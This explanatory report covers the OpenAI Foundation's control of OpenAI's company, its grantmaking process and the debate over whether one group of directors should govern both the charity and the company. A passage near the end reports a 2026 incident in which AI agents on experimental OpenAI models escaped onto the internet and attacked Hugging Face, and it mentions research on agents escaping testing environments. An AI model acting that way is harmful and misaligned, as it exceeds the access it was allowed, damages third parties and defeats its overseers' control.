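# Who decides how a nonprofit that controls a frontier AI company spends its money

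## How the OpenAI Foundation and its company fit together

The OpenAI Foundation is a charity in San Francisco that was called OpenAI, Inc. until October 2025. It makes grants and controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company behind ChatGPT. It owns about a quarter of the company. Both have the same mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI means AI that is about as capable as people across most kinds of intellectual work.

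When it took its new name, the Foundation promised $25 billion for health and for a programme on the risks of AI, which it calls AI resilience. The programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. Even a modest share of the $25 billion, if spent on AI safety, would make the Foundation a very large funder of that work. Eleven directors govern the Foundation. Nine are dual directors, who also vote on the company's board. The other two, the Foundation-only directors, may observe the company's board meetings but not vote.

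No other leading AI developer is controlled by a charity like the OpenAI Foundation. Anthropic has a trust that elects company directors, but that trust is not a grantmaker with billions to give away. So for now, asking how a nonprofit that controls a frontier AI company (one that builds the most advanced models) spends its money mostly means asking about the OpenAI Foundation.

### From research lab to shareholder

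OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary to scale up research and deployment, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The nonprofit's tax filings show that its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019 (Fortune, 2026). In its return for 2024, it reported about $7.6 million in grants under its main programme, which made it a small grantmaker even though it legally controlled one of the world's most valuable start-ups.

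OpenAI then set out to restructure. It dropped its first plan in May 2025 and said that the nonprofit would stay in control. That September, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, announced that the nonprofit would also receive shares in the company worth more than $100 billion (Taylor, 2025, *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*). OpenAI first had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Delaware's issued a statement of no objection, as Fortune reported, and California's signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on 27 October (California Attorney General, 2025). OpenAI announced the completed restructuring the next day.

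Some critics think the charity lost out, however large the deal's dollar value. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that the nonprofit had previously held most of the profit interests in the company. It gave up a claim on most of the distant profits in exchange for ordinary shares that it could turn into cash sooner.

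### Control and ownership come from different shares

The company is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit business with a stated public purpose. After the restructuring, the Foundation held 26% of its ordinary equity, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation's stake alone would make it the second-largest shareholder and would not be enough to control the company.

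The Foundation controls the company through Class N stock, a separate class of shares that only the Foundation holds. Under the California memorandum, the Foundation's board has the sole right to appoint the company's directors for as long as the Foundation keeps this stock. The board can also remove directors, but that right is not exclusive, according to Not For Private Gain, a coalition of advocates that monitors the restructuring. Someone else can therefore also remove a director, though only the Foundation can choose the successor.

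The Class N stock also gives the Foundation a veto over certain changes. The company needs the Foundation's written approval before it does any of the following:

- amends its corporate governance guidelines, or the part of its charter that states the mission;
- agrees to a sale of the company or of its material assets;
- issues more Class N stock, or (with some exceptions for one existing share class) creates other stock that can vote on directors;
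- changes its charter or bylaws in a way that falls disproportionately on the Class N holder.

These are all powers of the charity over the company, and nothing in the memorandum gives the company a vote on the charity's grants. Any influence the company has over the grants comes through people who work for or govern both organizations, and through the help it supplies. The memorandum provides for a services agreement that requires the company to lend the Foundation staff, AI models and other resources free of charge where the Foundation reasonably needs them. If the two cannot agree on what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that OpenAI has not made the agreement public.

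The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures for a model or stop its release, but it is not a grants committee.

### What the stake is worth, and what it can pay for

OpenAI valued the Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion in October 2025, and the figure had grown by the end of the year. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes The New York Times, which obtained the Foundation's 2025 tax return and breaks the total into about $140.2 billion of equity and about $26.8 billion of rights to further shares. The Foundation had started 2025 with about $14 million on hand.

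The $26.8 billion appears to be the warrant that the Foundation received in the restructuring. A warrant is a contractual right to obtain shares later at a set price. This one gives the Foundation more equity if the company's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the number of shares increases the further the price is above that threshold. OpenAI has not publicly given the reference price or the number of shares, which it describes only as "significant", an omission thezvi noted at the time. A 26% stake worth $130 billion implies a company worth $500 billion, so if the starting point is the October 2025 share price, the warrant pays off at a company value of roughly $5 trillion, before counting any new shares the company issues.

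The equity in the Foundation's headline figure is real wealth, but it exists largely on paper, as the Chronicle of Philanthropy observed, and the Foundation cannot fund a laboratory's salaries with unsold shares of a private company. The warrant cannot bring in any shares until about 2040. A stock market listing would make the equity easier to sell. *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (Inside Philanthropy, 2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 without settling on a date.

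### The legal terms

Fiduciary duty is a director's legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the organisation and its purpose. The Foundation's directors owe this duty to the Foundation, its mission and the public the mission is meant to benefit. A director who backed a grant to help the company's sales rather than to serve the mission would breach it. Dual directors also owe duties to the company, which has other shareholders. The California memorandum requires the Foundation to have them take yearly training on how the two sets of duties work.

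The duty is much more useful for ruling out bad reasons for spending money than for choosing between good ones. A board would probably not breach it by putting a billion dollars into Alzheimer's research and nothing into testing AI models, since both fall within a mission as broad as benefiting humanity.

Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is a public charity under US tax law, not a private foundation. A private foundation usually gets its money from a single source, such as a family or a company, and faces stricter rules: it must pay out about 5% of its assets each year, it can own only a limited share of a business, and it may not enter into most kinds of transaction with its own insiders. A charity that passes a test, such as having broad public support, counts as a public charity and is exempt from those rules. *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, Aprill's paper for UCLA's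 law school, explains why the nonprofit still qualifies as a public charity after the restructuring, which some commentators thought had made it a private foundation. The Foundation therefore files Form 990, the yearly return for public charities, rather than Form 990-PF, the one for private foundations.

Unlike a company, a charity has no shareholders who can sue if it wastes money. In the United States, the state attorney general, a state's chief legal officer, acts on the public's behalf instead. California's attorney general has primary responsibility for supervising charitable assets held in the state, including those of charities incorporated elsewhere. OpenAI's nonprofit falls under Delaware corporate law and is headquartered in California, so both states had a say in the restructuring.

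The California memorandum is the main public record of what that supervision involves. Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year. The Foundation must also give at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission, a weakening of the Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. None of the memorandum's 28 numbered clauses mentions the $25 billion, sets an amount for yearly grants or makes any grant subject to the attorney general's approval. The closest clause is the one on the directors' general duty to carry out the charitable purpose.

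### A grant from start to finish

The OpenAI Foundation's job advertisements are fairly specific about how it makes grants, and they contain much of what OpenAI has made public on the subject.

A grant usually begins with programme staff. The OpenAI Foundation's job advertisement *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* describes an officer who looks for promising projects, including organisations that do not exist yet and need a founder. The officer investigates each opportunity and then makes "grant recommendations to the board". The foundation's *Program Officer, High-Burden Diseases* describes a similar role in health. That officer finds, evaluates and recommends grants and writes memos to support decisions, but the advertisement does not specify who makes those decisions.

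According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Head of Grant Operations*, the holder of that post and the programme team then examine a prospective recipient's finances, legal position, governance and reputation. The head of grant operations also negotiates the grant agreement, confirms that the Foundation has all the approvals it needs before paying any money, and tracks payments. Afterwards, the recipient reports on its progress, the Foundation may amend or renew the grant, and the file is closed when the grant ends.

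OpenAI has said the least about the middle step, approval. The phrase about recommendations to the board suggests that directors approve at least some grants. The advertisements leave out whether the full board votes on each grant, whether a committee does, whether staff can approve smaller sums, and what happens when a director has ties to the recipient. Some of these rules may not have existed when the Foundation was recruiting, since the new head of grant operations was to help develop its grantmaking policies.

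The Foundation also does not yet have an obvious person between its staff and its board. In March 2026 it named Jacob Trefethen, previously a science and health grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, to run life sciences, and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, to run AI resilience. Taylor wrote in the same announcement, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, that the board was looking for an executive director. According to Not For Private Gain, the post was still empty in September. Without an executive director to approve grants, the programme heads presumably take their proposals straight to the board.

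### Commitments, awards and payments

A charity can announce money long before anyone receives it, so it helps to distinguish three stages. A commitment is a sum the Foundation has announced for a purpose, an award is a sum it has promised to a named recipient, and a payment is money it has transferred.

The People-First AI Fund, the Foundation's programme for community nonprofits, went through the first two stages, commitment and award, in a few months of 2026. In June the Foundation announced $50 million for that year's round. The OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities* shows that it had set priorities but had not yet chosen recipients, and applications were open until 15 July. On 1 October the Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) listed the 163 organisations that would share the money. The list does not show how much had been paid by then.

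The previous year's round was slower. Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) reported that the Foundation awarded $40.5 million of an initial $50 million to 208 nonprofits in December 2025. The Foundation did not announce the other $9.5 million until the following June.

Taylor (2025) announced the $25 billion commitment in *Built to benefit everyone* on the day of the restructuring, describing it as an initial focus. Taylor set no deadline and did not divide the money between health and AI resilience. Zaremba later gave the timing as "in the years ahead" in *Resilience in the age of AI*. The commitment equals about 15% of the value of the Foundation's holdings at the end of 2025.

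In March 2026 Taylor added a shorter-term target of at least $1 billion over the next year, across life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience and community programmes. This overlaps only partly with the $25 billion, which covers just health and AI resilience, so money for job training or local newspapers counts only towards the $1 billion. Taylor did not say how much of the $1 billion would go to AI resilience.

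The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) that by early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and had paid out several hundred million dollars. The site does not say whether all the approved money already had named recipients. It also gives no breakdown by programme, so the share that went to AI safety is unclear.

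## The case for one group of directors over both charity and company

OpenAI deliberately has nine people vote on both the Foundation's money and the company's business. On its structure page, OpenAI says the charity's directors also sit on the company's board so that the mission, long-term incentives and commercial success "advance together", and "to avoid fragmented governance". The Chronicle of Philanthropy described OpenAI as seeing the tight link as an advantage.

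In December 2024, Taylor wanted the nonprofit to have more independence as well as more resources, according to Axios' *OpenAI's chairman wrestles with the company's future* (2024). But OpenAI was then planning to spin off the company, so the nonprofit would have become independent by giving up control. A charity with no role in running a company can easily have its own board. Once OpenAI decided that the nonprofit would keep control, the nonprofit needed directors who could oversee a very large AI business.

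OpenAI does not seem to have published a full defence of the shared board in one place. Its reasons appear in the structure page, Taylor's notes, a letter from its lawyers and a talk by two executives, and some are much stronger than others.

### One mission

The simplest argument goes like this:

- The Foundation and the company have the same mission.
- Directors of either one owe their loyalty to that mission.
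- So a dual director has only one loyalty, and no reason to favour the company when voting on a grant.

On paper, the charity and the company have the same mission. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Taylor repeated this point under oath in May 2026. He was testifying in the trial of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, who accused it of betraying its charitable purpose.

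The claim about loyalty is harder to defend, partly because of a letter OpenAI's own lawyers wrote to California's attorney general in May 2025, when OpenAI was still working out the restructuring. *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) explains that directors of a Delaware PBC must balance three interests: the public benefit (here, the mission), the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the interests of shareholders. A charity has no shareholders. Not For Private Gain objected before the deal closed that the company's directors would have no duty to put the mission above investors.

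OpenAI's executives rely on the same difference when they praise the Safety and Security Committee. In OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025), the transcript of a talk given days after the restructuring, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon pointed out that the committee belongs to the nonprofit, so its members must decide according to the mission. This is an advantage only if the company's directors might weigh something besides the mission.

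When dual directors vote on a grant, they act for the Foundation, so their legal duty at that moment is to the charity. OpenAI also believes that the company's success serves the mission. Its lawyers quoted the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles, which says OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI to address AGI's impact on society effectively. If that belief is right, a director who wants the company to do well and a director who cares only about the mission will usually vote the same way.

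The interests of the charity and the company would almost certainly align on a grant for Alzheimer's research. But a grant to an outside laboratory to test OpenAI's models and publish their faults could serve the mission while losing the company customers. The argument that one group of directors can serve both because they share a mission works only if such cases are rare, or if directors can put the company's interests aside when one comes up.

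### Control matters more than grants

OpenAI's strongest argument is probably that a charity that controls a leading AI developer can do more for safety through the company than through its grants. This would follow if, as Kwon said in the talk, whoever releases the most advanced AI will determine how safety standards are set. The Foundation can stop the release of a dangerous model, whereas a grantee that finds the same danger can only publish its findings and hope that somebody acts. Not For Private Gain, which opposes the restructuring, also lists the power to halt a release among the nonprofit's rights. Kwon described a more modest role for the charity's grants, which was to fill gaps in the institutions around AI.

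The argument so far supports the charity's control of the company. The case for shared directors also assumes that people can control a company well only if they help run it. Charity directors who also sit on the company's board see budgets, launch plans and safety problems as they arise. They are also unlikely to approve something as company directors and then block it as charity directors, which is presumably what OpenAI means by avoiding fragmented governance.

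OpenAI's history lends this argument some support. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, who returned within days. Tasha McCauley, a director who voted to fire him, testified that the board had doubted whether it could trust what Altman told it, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Helen Toner, who also voted to fire him, testified that Microsoft's offer to hire Altman and the staff changed the board's view of how best to pursue the mission, Luciano-Adams reported. The nonprofit had legal control but could not uphold its decision. A charity board that knew the company only from outside might well have the same trouble.

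It is less clear that sharing directors would solve the problem. The directors of 2023 lacked reliable information and staff support, and also sitting on the company's board would not guarantee either. Dual directors still depend on the company's executives for much of what they know, and one dual director, Altman, is the company's chief executive.

OpenAI's board structure also weakens the argument. Two directors sit only on the Foundation's board and have no vote on the company's. One is Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. The other is Paul Christiano, a researcher who led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) from 2017 to 2021. When Christiano joined, Taylor said in the OpenAI Foundation's announcement that he would strengthen the board's oversight and the committee's work. If Kolter and Christiano can oversee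 the safety of OpenAI's models without a company vote, it is hard to see why directors would need one to choose grants.

The argument also depends on directors using their power. Kolter testified that, in Kolter's experience, OpenAI had not put profit over safety, and that about 200 people there worked on safety, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Rosie Campbell, a former employee, told the same jury that OpenAI decided in 2024 to dissolve the team Campbell worked on, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. Campbell thought the mission would be hard to achieve without such work, The Mendocino Voice reported. Kolter is a serving director and Campbell left over the change, so neither is a neutral witness.

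Even if control of the company is worth more than every grant the Foundation will ever make, that only helps to decide who should oversee it. The board could still let other people choose the grants.

### Knowing what the models can do

Funding for defences against AI risks is most useful if it arrives before the risks do. A funder of biosecurity, for instance, would like to know a year ahead whether AI models will become much more useful to someone designing a pathogen. People inside a leading AI company see unreleased models and research plans, so they should be among the first to know. A charity whose directors also oversee such a company should therefore be better at choosing which defences to fund than one whose directors learn about new models from the news.

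Kwon came close to making this argument when an audience member asked how the Foundation would hire. He answered that the board would decide, and that it would look for people who had run large nonprofits, who would then get input from people at OpenAI about where the technology was going. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, spoke alongside Kwon. He said OpenAI expected to build an AI researcher that would help find cures, and that this was part of the thinking behind the $25 billion. A charity that plans its health spending around a technology that doesn't exist yet has good reason to work closely with the people building it.

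Some of OpenAI's directors have expertise that is useful to a charity spending money on health, cybersecurity and model safety, but they gained it before they joined the board and would have it even without a vote at the company. In the May 2025 letter, OpenAI's lawyers listed eight independent directors and their qualifications. Sue Desmond-Hellmann had run the Gates Foundation, one of the world's largest grantmakers. Paul Nakasone had led the National Security Agency and knew cyber defence. Kolter headed the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and did research on AI safety. Most of the other five made their careers in business.

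The expertise argument supports shared directors only if a company seat gives them useful knowledge they could not get some other way. The Foundation's observer seats and the staff it can borrow from the company may already supply some of it. Directors also have to use that knowledge in grant decisions without bringing in too much of the company's outlook. Someone who has spent years approving OpenAI's approach to safety may be slow to fund researchers who think that approach is wrong.

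### A charity that grows with the company

In the note announcing the $25 billion commitment, Taylor wrote that the nonprofit's stake will be worth more as the company succeeds, and that the nonprofit will use this wealth for philanthropy. The Foundation owns 26% of the company, so every $100 billion added to the company's value adds $26 billion to the Foundation's stake, more than the whole commitment. By the trial in May 2026, OpenAI's lawyers put the stake at about $200 billion, up from $130 billion in October.

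The restructuring also made this wealth available earlier. Achiam said the nonprofit would have waited a long time for serious money under the old structure. Figures reported by Luciano-Adams from David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, help explain why. Under terms agreed in 2023, the company needed to make $275 billion to pay its investors their target returns, and only about $6 billion of that was for the nonprofit. Its claim on the remaining profits came after those payments.

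At the trial, one of OpenAI's lawyers asked Schizer whether a lack of money kept OpenAI from pursuing any part of its mission. Schizer replied that it could have had more if the board had done its job. The question was a good one, but it undercuts the argument from growth. If the charity already has enough money for its mission, making it richer is a weak reason to share directors with the company.

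The Foundation would gain just as much from a rise in the value of its 26% stake if its board were entirely separate from the company's. OpenAI's lawyers made the stronger claim in the May 2025 letter that nonprofit control would keep charitable funding "prioritized, sustained, and commensurate with the PBC's revenues and profits". Directors could try to make that happen, for example by having the company buy back some of the Foundation's shares for cash. The case for shared directors therefore holds only if they will turn the company's growth into money for grants, even when the company would rather spend it on data centres, and approve good grants that might hurt the share price.

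### Time to build a foundation

OpenAI can also defend the arrangement on the practical ground that the Foundation is new and still hiring. At the October 2025 talk, Achiam admitted that nobody knew exactly how the Foundation would operate, and Kwon said the Foundation was on about its third day. In March 2026, Taylor named five senior hires, three of whom had worked at OpenAI. A later Foundation recruitment page describes the team as "still small" and advertises more than 20 roles.

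A charity in that position needs experienced directors at once, and the existing ones already knew the organisation. Finding a new board first would probably have delayed the early grants. These are reasonable grounds for sharing a board for the first year or two, but not indefinitely, and OpenAI has not described the arrangement as temporary. When it restructured, OpenAI promised on its structure page that within a year a second director would serve only the Foundation. The Foundation now has two such directors, and the page lists no further changes.

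The recruitment page also describes the Foundation as a separate nonprofit corporation that "operates independently". It is a separate corporation, but because it shares so many directors with the company, whether it operates independently depends on what OpenAI means. The claim is compatible with the shared directors if the Foundation's staff find, investigate and choose grants on their own and the directors only set broad policy. But in the job advertisement, programme officers send recommendations to the board, which suggests that the directors do more than that.

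### Support from outside OpenAI

At the trial, OpenAI called two law professors to answer Schizer, who had testified that OpenAI's governance departed from nonprofit custom. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that Daniel Hemel of New York University found that 92% of the 100 largest US charities had for-profit subsidiaries. In most of the cases he examined, the charity had less control over its subsidiary than OpenAI's nonprofit has over the company. John Coates of Harvard disputed Schizer's view that the nonprofit had got a bad deal from its transactions with the company and Microsoft.

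Hemel's figures are good evidence that charities often own businesses. OpenAI's lawyers had made a similar point in 2025 with the example of Mozilla, whose foundation controls the company behind the Firefox browser. But the 92% is a count of charities with subsidiaries, not of charities that put the same people on both boards. In the press accounts of their testimony, neither Hemel nor Coates defends that practice. Neither was disinterested, since both appeared as OpenAI's witnesses. OpenAI's lawyers had retained Hemel, according to Compass Lexecon (2026), a consultancy that worked with Hemel on the case. Schizer was not disinterested either, since Musk's side paid him $1,500 an hour.

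The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding and dismissed the claims, so the court did not rule on whether the structure was good.

No lawyer or governance scholar independent of OpenAI seems to have publicly defended the shared board. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of international business at Tufts University, raised the overlap as an issue in Tufts Now's *Elon Musk Lost, but Did the Public Interest Lose Too?* (2026). The arrangement may lack public defenders partly because it is common elsewhere. Parent companies routinely put their own people on their subsidiaries' boards. That causes little trouble when the parent owns the whole business, but outside shareholders own about three quarters of OpenAI's business.

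## The case for separating the charity's board from the company's

Critics of the shared board argue that some of the grants that would help the public most could cost the company's outside shareholders money, so they want one group of people to oversee the company and another to give away the charity's money.

Much of the organised criticism comes from EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups. It formed after OpenAI considered ending nonprofit control, the Chronicle of Philanthropy reports. Two of its most visible members are Orson Aguilar, who runs the advocacy group LatinoProsperity, and Catherine Bracy, who founded TechEquity, a nonprofit that works on social mobility. Altman told Bracy in 2022 that he would never let OpenAI go corporate, and she more or less believed him, according to Vox's *OpenAI accidentally built one of the world's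 richest charities. Now what?* By January 2026 she was calling the Foundation "a glorified corporate social responsibility program", whether it spent $50 million or $50 billion.

Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, had predicted much the same while OpenAI was still planning the restructuring. He said in a statement from the group that the nonprofit would in effect become "a corporate foundation designed to advance the interests of the for-profit". Companies set up corporate foundations to do their charitable giving, often for causes that suit their business or reputation. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on nonprofits at UCLA's law school, also thought OpenAI was moving towards a corporate foundation, although she said in *Inside OpenAI's controversial plan to abandon its nonprofit* that such a foundation could do a lot of good.

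### How the company's interests could shape the grants

When a company's shareholders pay for its giving, it is hard to object if the giving also helps the company. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a member of the coalition, argues that a nonprofit's assets belong to the public, not to its founders or executives. If she is right, the Foundation should not pass over a good grant because it would hurt OpenAI's business.

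Suppose the Foundation receives two proposals. A policy institute wants to draft rules that would make AI companies delay risky models, and a charity wants to teach small businesses to use AI. The first could slow OpenAI down, while the second could bring it goodwill and perhaps customers. A director who spends much of the year thinking about the company's growth may find the second more practical. The director can hold back the first without voting against it, by asking for more evidence or a smaller budget, and programme staff will soon learn not to write up proposals like it.

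There is little public evidence that this has happened. None of these critics appears to have identified a grant that directors turned down to protect the company, though an outsider would be unlikely to hear of one.

The critics have better evidence that the Foundation sometimes pays for things a company might pay for itself. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a national nonprofit that will help American workers adapt to AI. According to Not For Private Gain, Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute from their for-profit businesses. The group worries that OpenAI is using charitable money for something the company could fund itself. Helping workers is still within the Foundation's mission, so although the grant may have saved the company money, the example doesn't show that it was a bad grant.

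One early grant is evidence against the critics' argument. The Foundation awarded $450,000 to PICO California, a network of faith and community groups that belongs to the EyesOnOpenAI coalition. PICO's director told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that the grant put no limits on advocacy beyond those that apply to any charity, and that PICO would stay in the coalition. The Foundation was evidently willing to fund at least one critic. But the grant came from a broad community fund, and a programme that paid people to find dangerous faults in OpenAI's models would be a harder test of that willingness.

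OpenAI has also treated some critics much less generously. During its litigation with Musk, it subpoenaed several nonprofits, including the San Francisco Foundation, for internal communications about their organising and funding, looking for ties to Musk. Robert Ross, who had served on a temporary commission that advised OpenAI on its charitable work, called the subpoenas "distressing". A group seeking a grant from the OpenAI Foundation now has to consider how the company might respond to its criticism, even if the Foundation's staff would not hold it against the group.

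### Honest directors would still have a conflict

Critics often claim both that OpenAI's leaders want money or power more than they want to serve the mission, and that the same people should not sit on the charity's board and the company's, whatever their motives.

The EyesOnOpenAI coalition relied heavily on the claim about motive in its May 2026 letter to Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. The letter, summarised in Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), drew on evidence from the Musk trial. The coalition argued that OpenAI's leaders had judged its governance by what they personally stood to gain. It also cited text messages between Altman and two Microsoft executives, Kevin Scott and Satya Nadella, as grounds for asking whether Microsoft had hand-picked the board. Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* reports that the coalition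 wrote to Bonta again later that month about a contract with the chip company Cerebras and executives' ties to that company.

The trial did not settle these serious accusations, because Musk brought his claims too late. The accusations are also a weak reason to redesign a board, because if the problem is a few self-interested people, OpenAI could replace them and keep the structure.

The structural argument for separate boards is harder to answer. A critic quoted in Nonprofit Quarterly's *Coalition Challenges OpenAI's Nonprofit Governance* said that when the two leaderships overlap too much, it becomes hard to tell whose interests they are serving. That would be true even if every director acted in good faith. Directors who serve on both boards know how a grant could hurt the company. They may reject a proposal for good reasons, but nobody outside can check whether those were the real reasons.

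A November 2026 lawsuit makes the difficulty more concrete. California Attorney General Bonta sued over an incident that July, in which AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the Foundation and the company as defendants. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety.

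A university might, for example, ask the Foundation to fund research on how AI agents escape from testing environments. The grant would suit the AI resilience programme, but the findings might help the state's case. Directors who sit on both boards would then be deciding whether to fund possible evidence against a company they help run. A separate board would still have a conflict, because the state is suing the Foundation too, but its members would not be defending the company's record as well as the charity's.

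### The October 2026 Report Card

A year after the restructuring, critics published the *OpenAI Report Card*, which assesses OpenAI's conduct against the law and the California memorandum. The publisher appears to be the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, since the Report Card quotes its May letter with the words "as we wrote".

The coalition concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". OpenAI appointed Christiano, the second Foundation-only director, on 9 September, about six weeks before the memorandum's deadline. The coalition suspects that the appointment had more to do with public relations after the Hugging Face attack than with better governance. It also points out that David Vélez and Robin Vince, the two finance executives who joined in July, sit on both boards. OpenAI could have put either of them on the Foundation's board alone, so the overlap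 is at least partly its choice.

The coalition is harsher about AI safety. It accuses OpenAI of removing "safety" from its mission statement and dissolving four safety teams in roughly two years. Not For Private Gain treats the mission as unchanged by the restructuring, so the first accusation is at least open to dispute. The second, if accurate, is more worrying for anyone hoping the Foundation will fund AI safety, because nine of the people who would approve the grants were also responsible for overseeing the company for all or part of that time. Still, a director might close an internal team and fund the same work elsewhere. The Report Card's verdicts on the board and on safety are about how OpenAI runs itself, so they are only indirect evidence about the Foundation's grants.

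### A separate or mostly separate board

The critics have not agreed on one remedy. In CalMatters' *Why California's attorney general must continue the investigation into OpenAI* (2025), Aguilar and Bracy said the nonprofit's board needed "true independence". The coalition was more cautious in its May 2026 letter. It asked Bonta for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a review of whether the Foundation's governance protects those assets from conflicts of interest, but did not ask for a particular number of separate directors.

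A mostly separate board would not require a very large change. Six of the current eleven directors would be a majority, and two already sit only on the Foundation's board. Four of the nine dual directors would have to leave the company's board or be replaced on the Foundation's. The other five could still tell their colleagues what was happening at the company, and could leave the room when the board discussed a grant that might hurt it. If all nine dual directors left the room today, only Kolter and Christiano would remain.

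The Foundation would keep its Class N stock, and with it formal control of the company, in either a partial or a full separation. But a fully separate board would have to rely on observer seats and reports from the company, and the directors who fired Altman in 2023 found that legal control was of little use without good information. A separate board might also clash with the company more often, and its main power would be to replace company directors, which is a drastic response to most disagreements.

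Separating the boards could also cost the Foundation money. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, the critics Aguilar and Bracy (2026) warned investors that a charity controls the company they are buying into and has a duty to put its mission above the share price. Separate directors would probably take that duty more seriously. If investors then paid less for the shares, the Foundation's own stake would fall in value. The critics can reasonably reply that this loss comes with having a charity in control.

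### An independent body for grants

OpenAI could also keep the shared board but let a group with no ties to the company choose the grants. None of these critics seems to have published a detailed design for such a group. OpenAI's own nonprofit commission, the temporary group on which Ross served, did recommend a clearer separation between OpenAI's charitable mission and its commercial aims, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. Its advice was not binding, and it disbanded after submitting its report.

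Of these remedies, an independent grants body would reduce the board's control the least, because the board would keep all its powers over the company. The grants body would have less early knowledge of new models than the directors do, though the Foundation could arrange confidential briefings. Its independence would be fragile, because the board would remain legally responsible for the money and, unless the Foundation's rules prevented it, could cut the body's budget or abolish it after an embarrassing grant. A budget fixed for several years and members the board could not easily remove would help.

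Not For Private Gain has asked for an independent chief executive for the nonprofit, a smaller change than separating the boards. The chief executive could stand between the programme staff and the directors who sit on both boards, but would still answer to those directors.

### Moving the money to a new charity

EyesOnOpenAI's original plan was more radical. The San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* describes a petition, signed by more than fifty organisations, that asked California's attorney general to determine the full market value of the nonprofit's assets and have OpenAI transfer that value to independent nonprofits. Fred Blackwell, who runs the foundation, told KQED in *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* that the signatories did not oppose every conversion to a for-profit, but wanted an independent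 organisation to come out of it.

Their model was Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that began as a nonprofit. After moving assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s, it gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. California's health conversions produced foundations led independently of the companies that had created their wealth. That separation works well for a charity that is leaving a business, but it is less obviously right for one whose main value may lie in controlling the business. An interviewee told Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that a spun-off OpenAI charity would lose its "inside track" to guide the company's work, and that money could hardly make up for it.

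Public Citizen argued in *California's Attorney General Must Investigate OpenAI's Non-Profit Status and Valuation* that if the nonprofit no longer served its purpose, the state should dissolve it and give the value of its assets to other charities, such as foundations for AI ethics and safety. If California did this today, someone would have to decide what happened to the Class N stock and the power to stop a model's release. The public could end up with a better grantmaker but no charity in charge of OpenAI.

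To avoid this problem, Aguilar and Bracy proposed in a 2025 CalMatters article that only the assets "unrelated to governance" move to a new charity. The restructuring has since made that easier, because control and ownership now come from different shares. As Aguilar and Bracy wrote in July 2026, the Foundation can "divest its equity stake at any time and still control the board". It could give its ordinary shares to an independent charity, keep the Class N stock and concentrate on overseeing the company.

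This is probably the best of the critics' proposals, but it has costs of its own:

- The Foundation would need money for its own lawyers and technical experts, or it would depend on help from the company it oversees. Keeping 1% of a $130 billion stake would leave it $1.3 billion.
- The new charity would still want OpenAI's share price to rise until it had sold most of its shares. The coalition already wants the Foundation to diversify in case AI valuations collapse, and selling shares would also weaken this conflict.
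- The dual directors would have to agree to give the money away, or the state would have to force them. The memorandum does not require a transfer.

An independent charity might not spend more on AI safety, either. Bell's concerns about AI include its effects on children, the economy and the workplace, and a charity could spend billions on any of these. The people who chose the new charity's first directors and wrote its purpose would largely decide how much went to preventing dangerous AI.

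### A deadline for spending

Some critics worry as much about how little the Foundation spends as about who chooses the grants. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, a California grantmaker that supports low-income workers, called the first community grants "an embarrassingly small amount of money". The grants totaled $40.5 million, about 0.03% of the Foundation's $130 billion in assets. Howard also objected that the Foundation has no obligation to distribute its wealth.

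A spending timetable would address that. If the Foundation had to spend 5% a year, as a private foundation must, a stake worth $200 billion would require about $10 billion a year, ten times the minimum Taylor set in March. It could raise the money by selling ordinary shares and keep the Class N stock. But large sales of a private company's shares may be slow or fetch a poor price, and a small staff would struggle to spend so much well.

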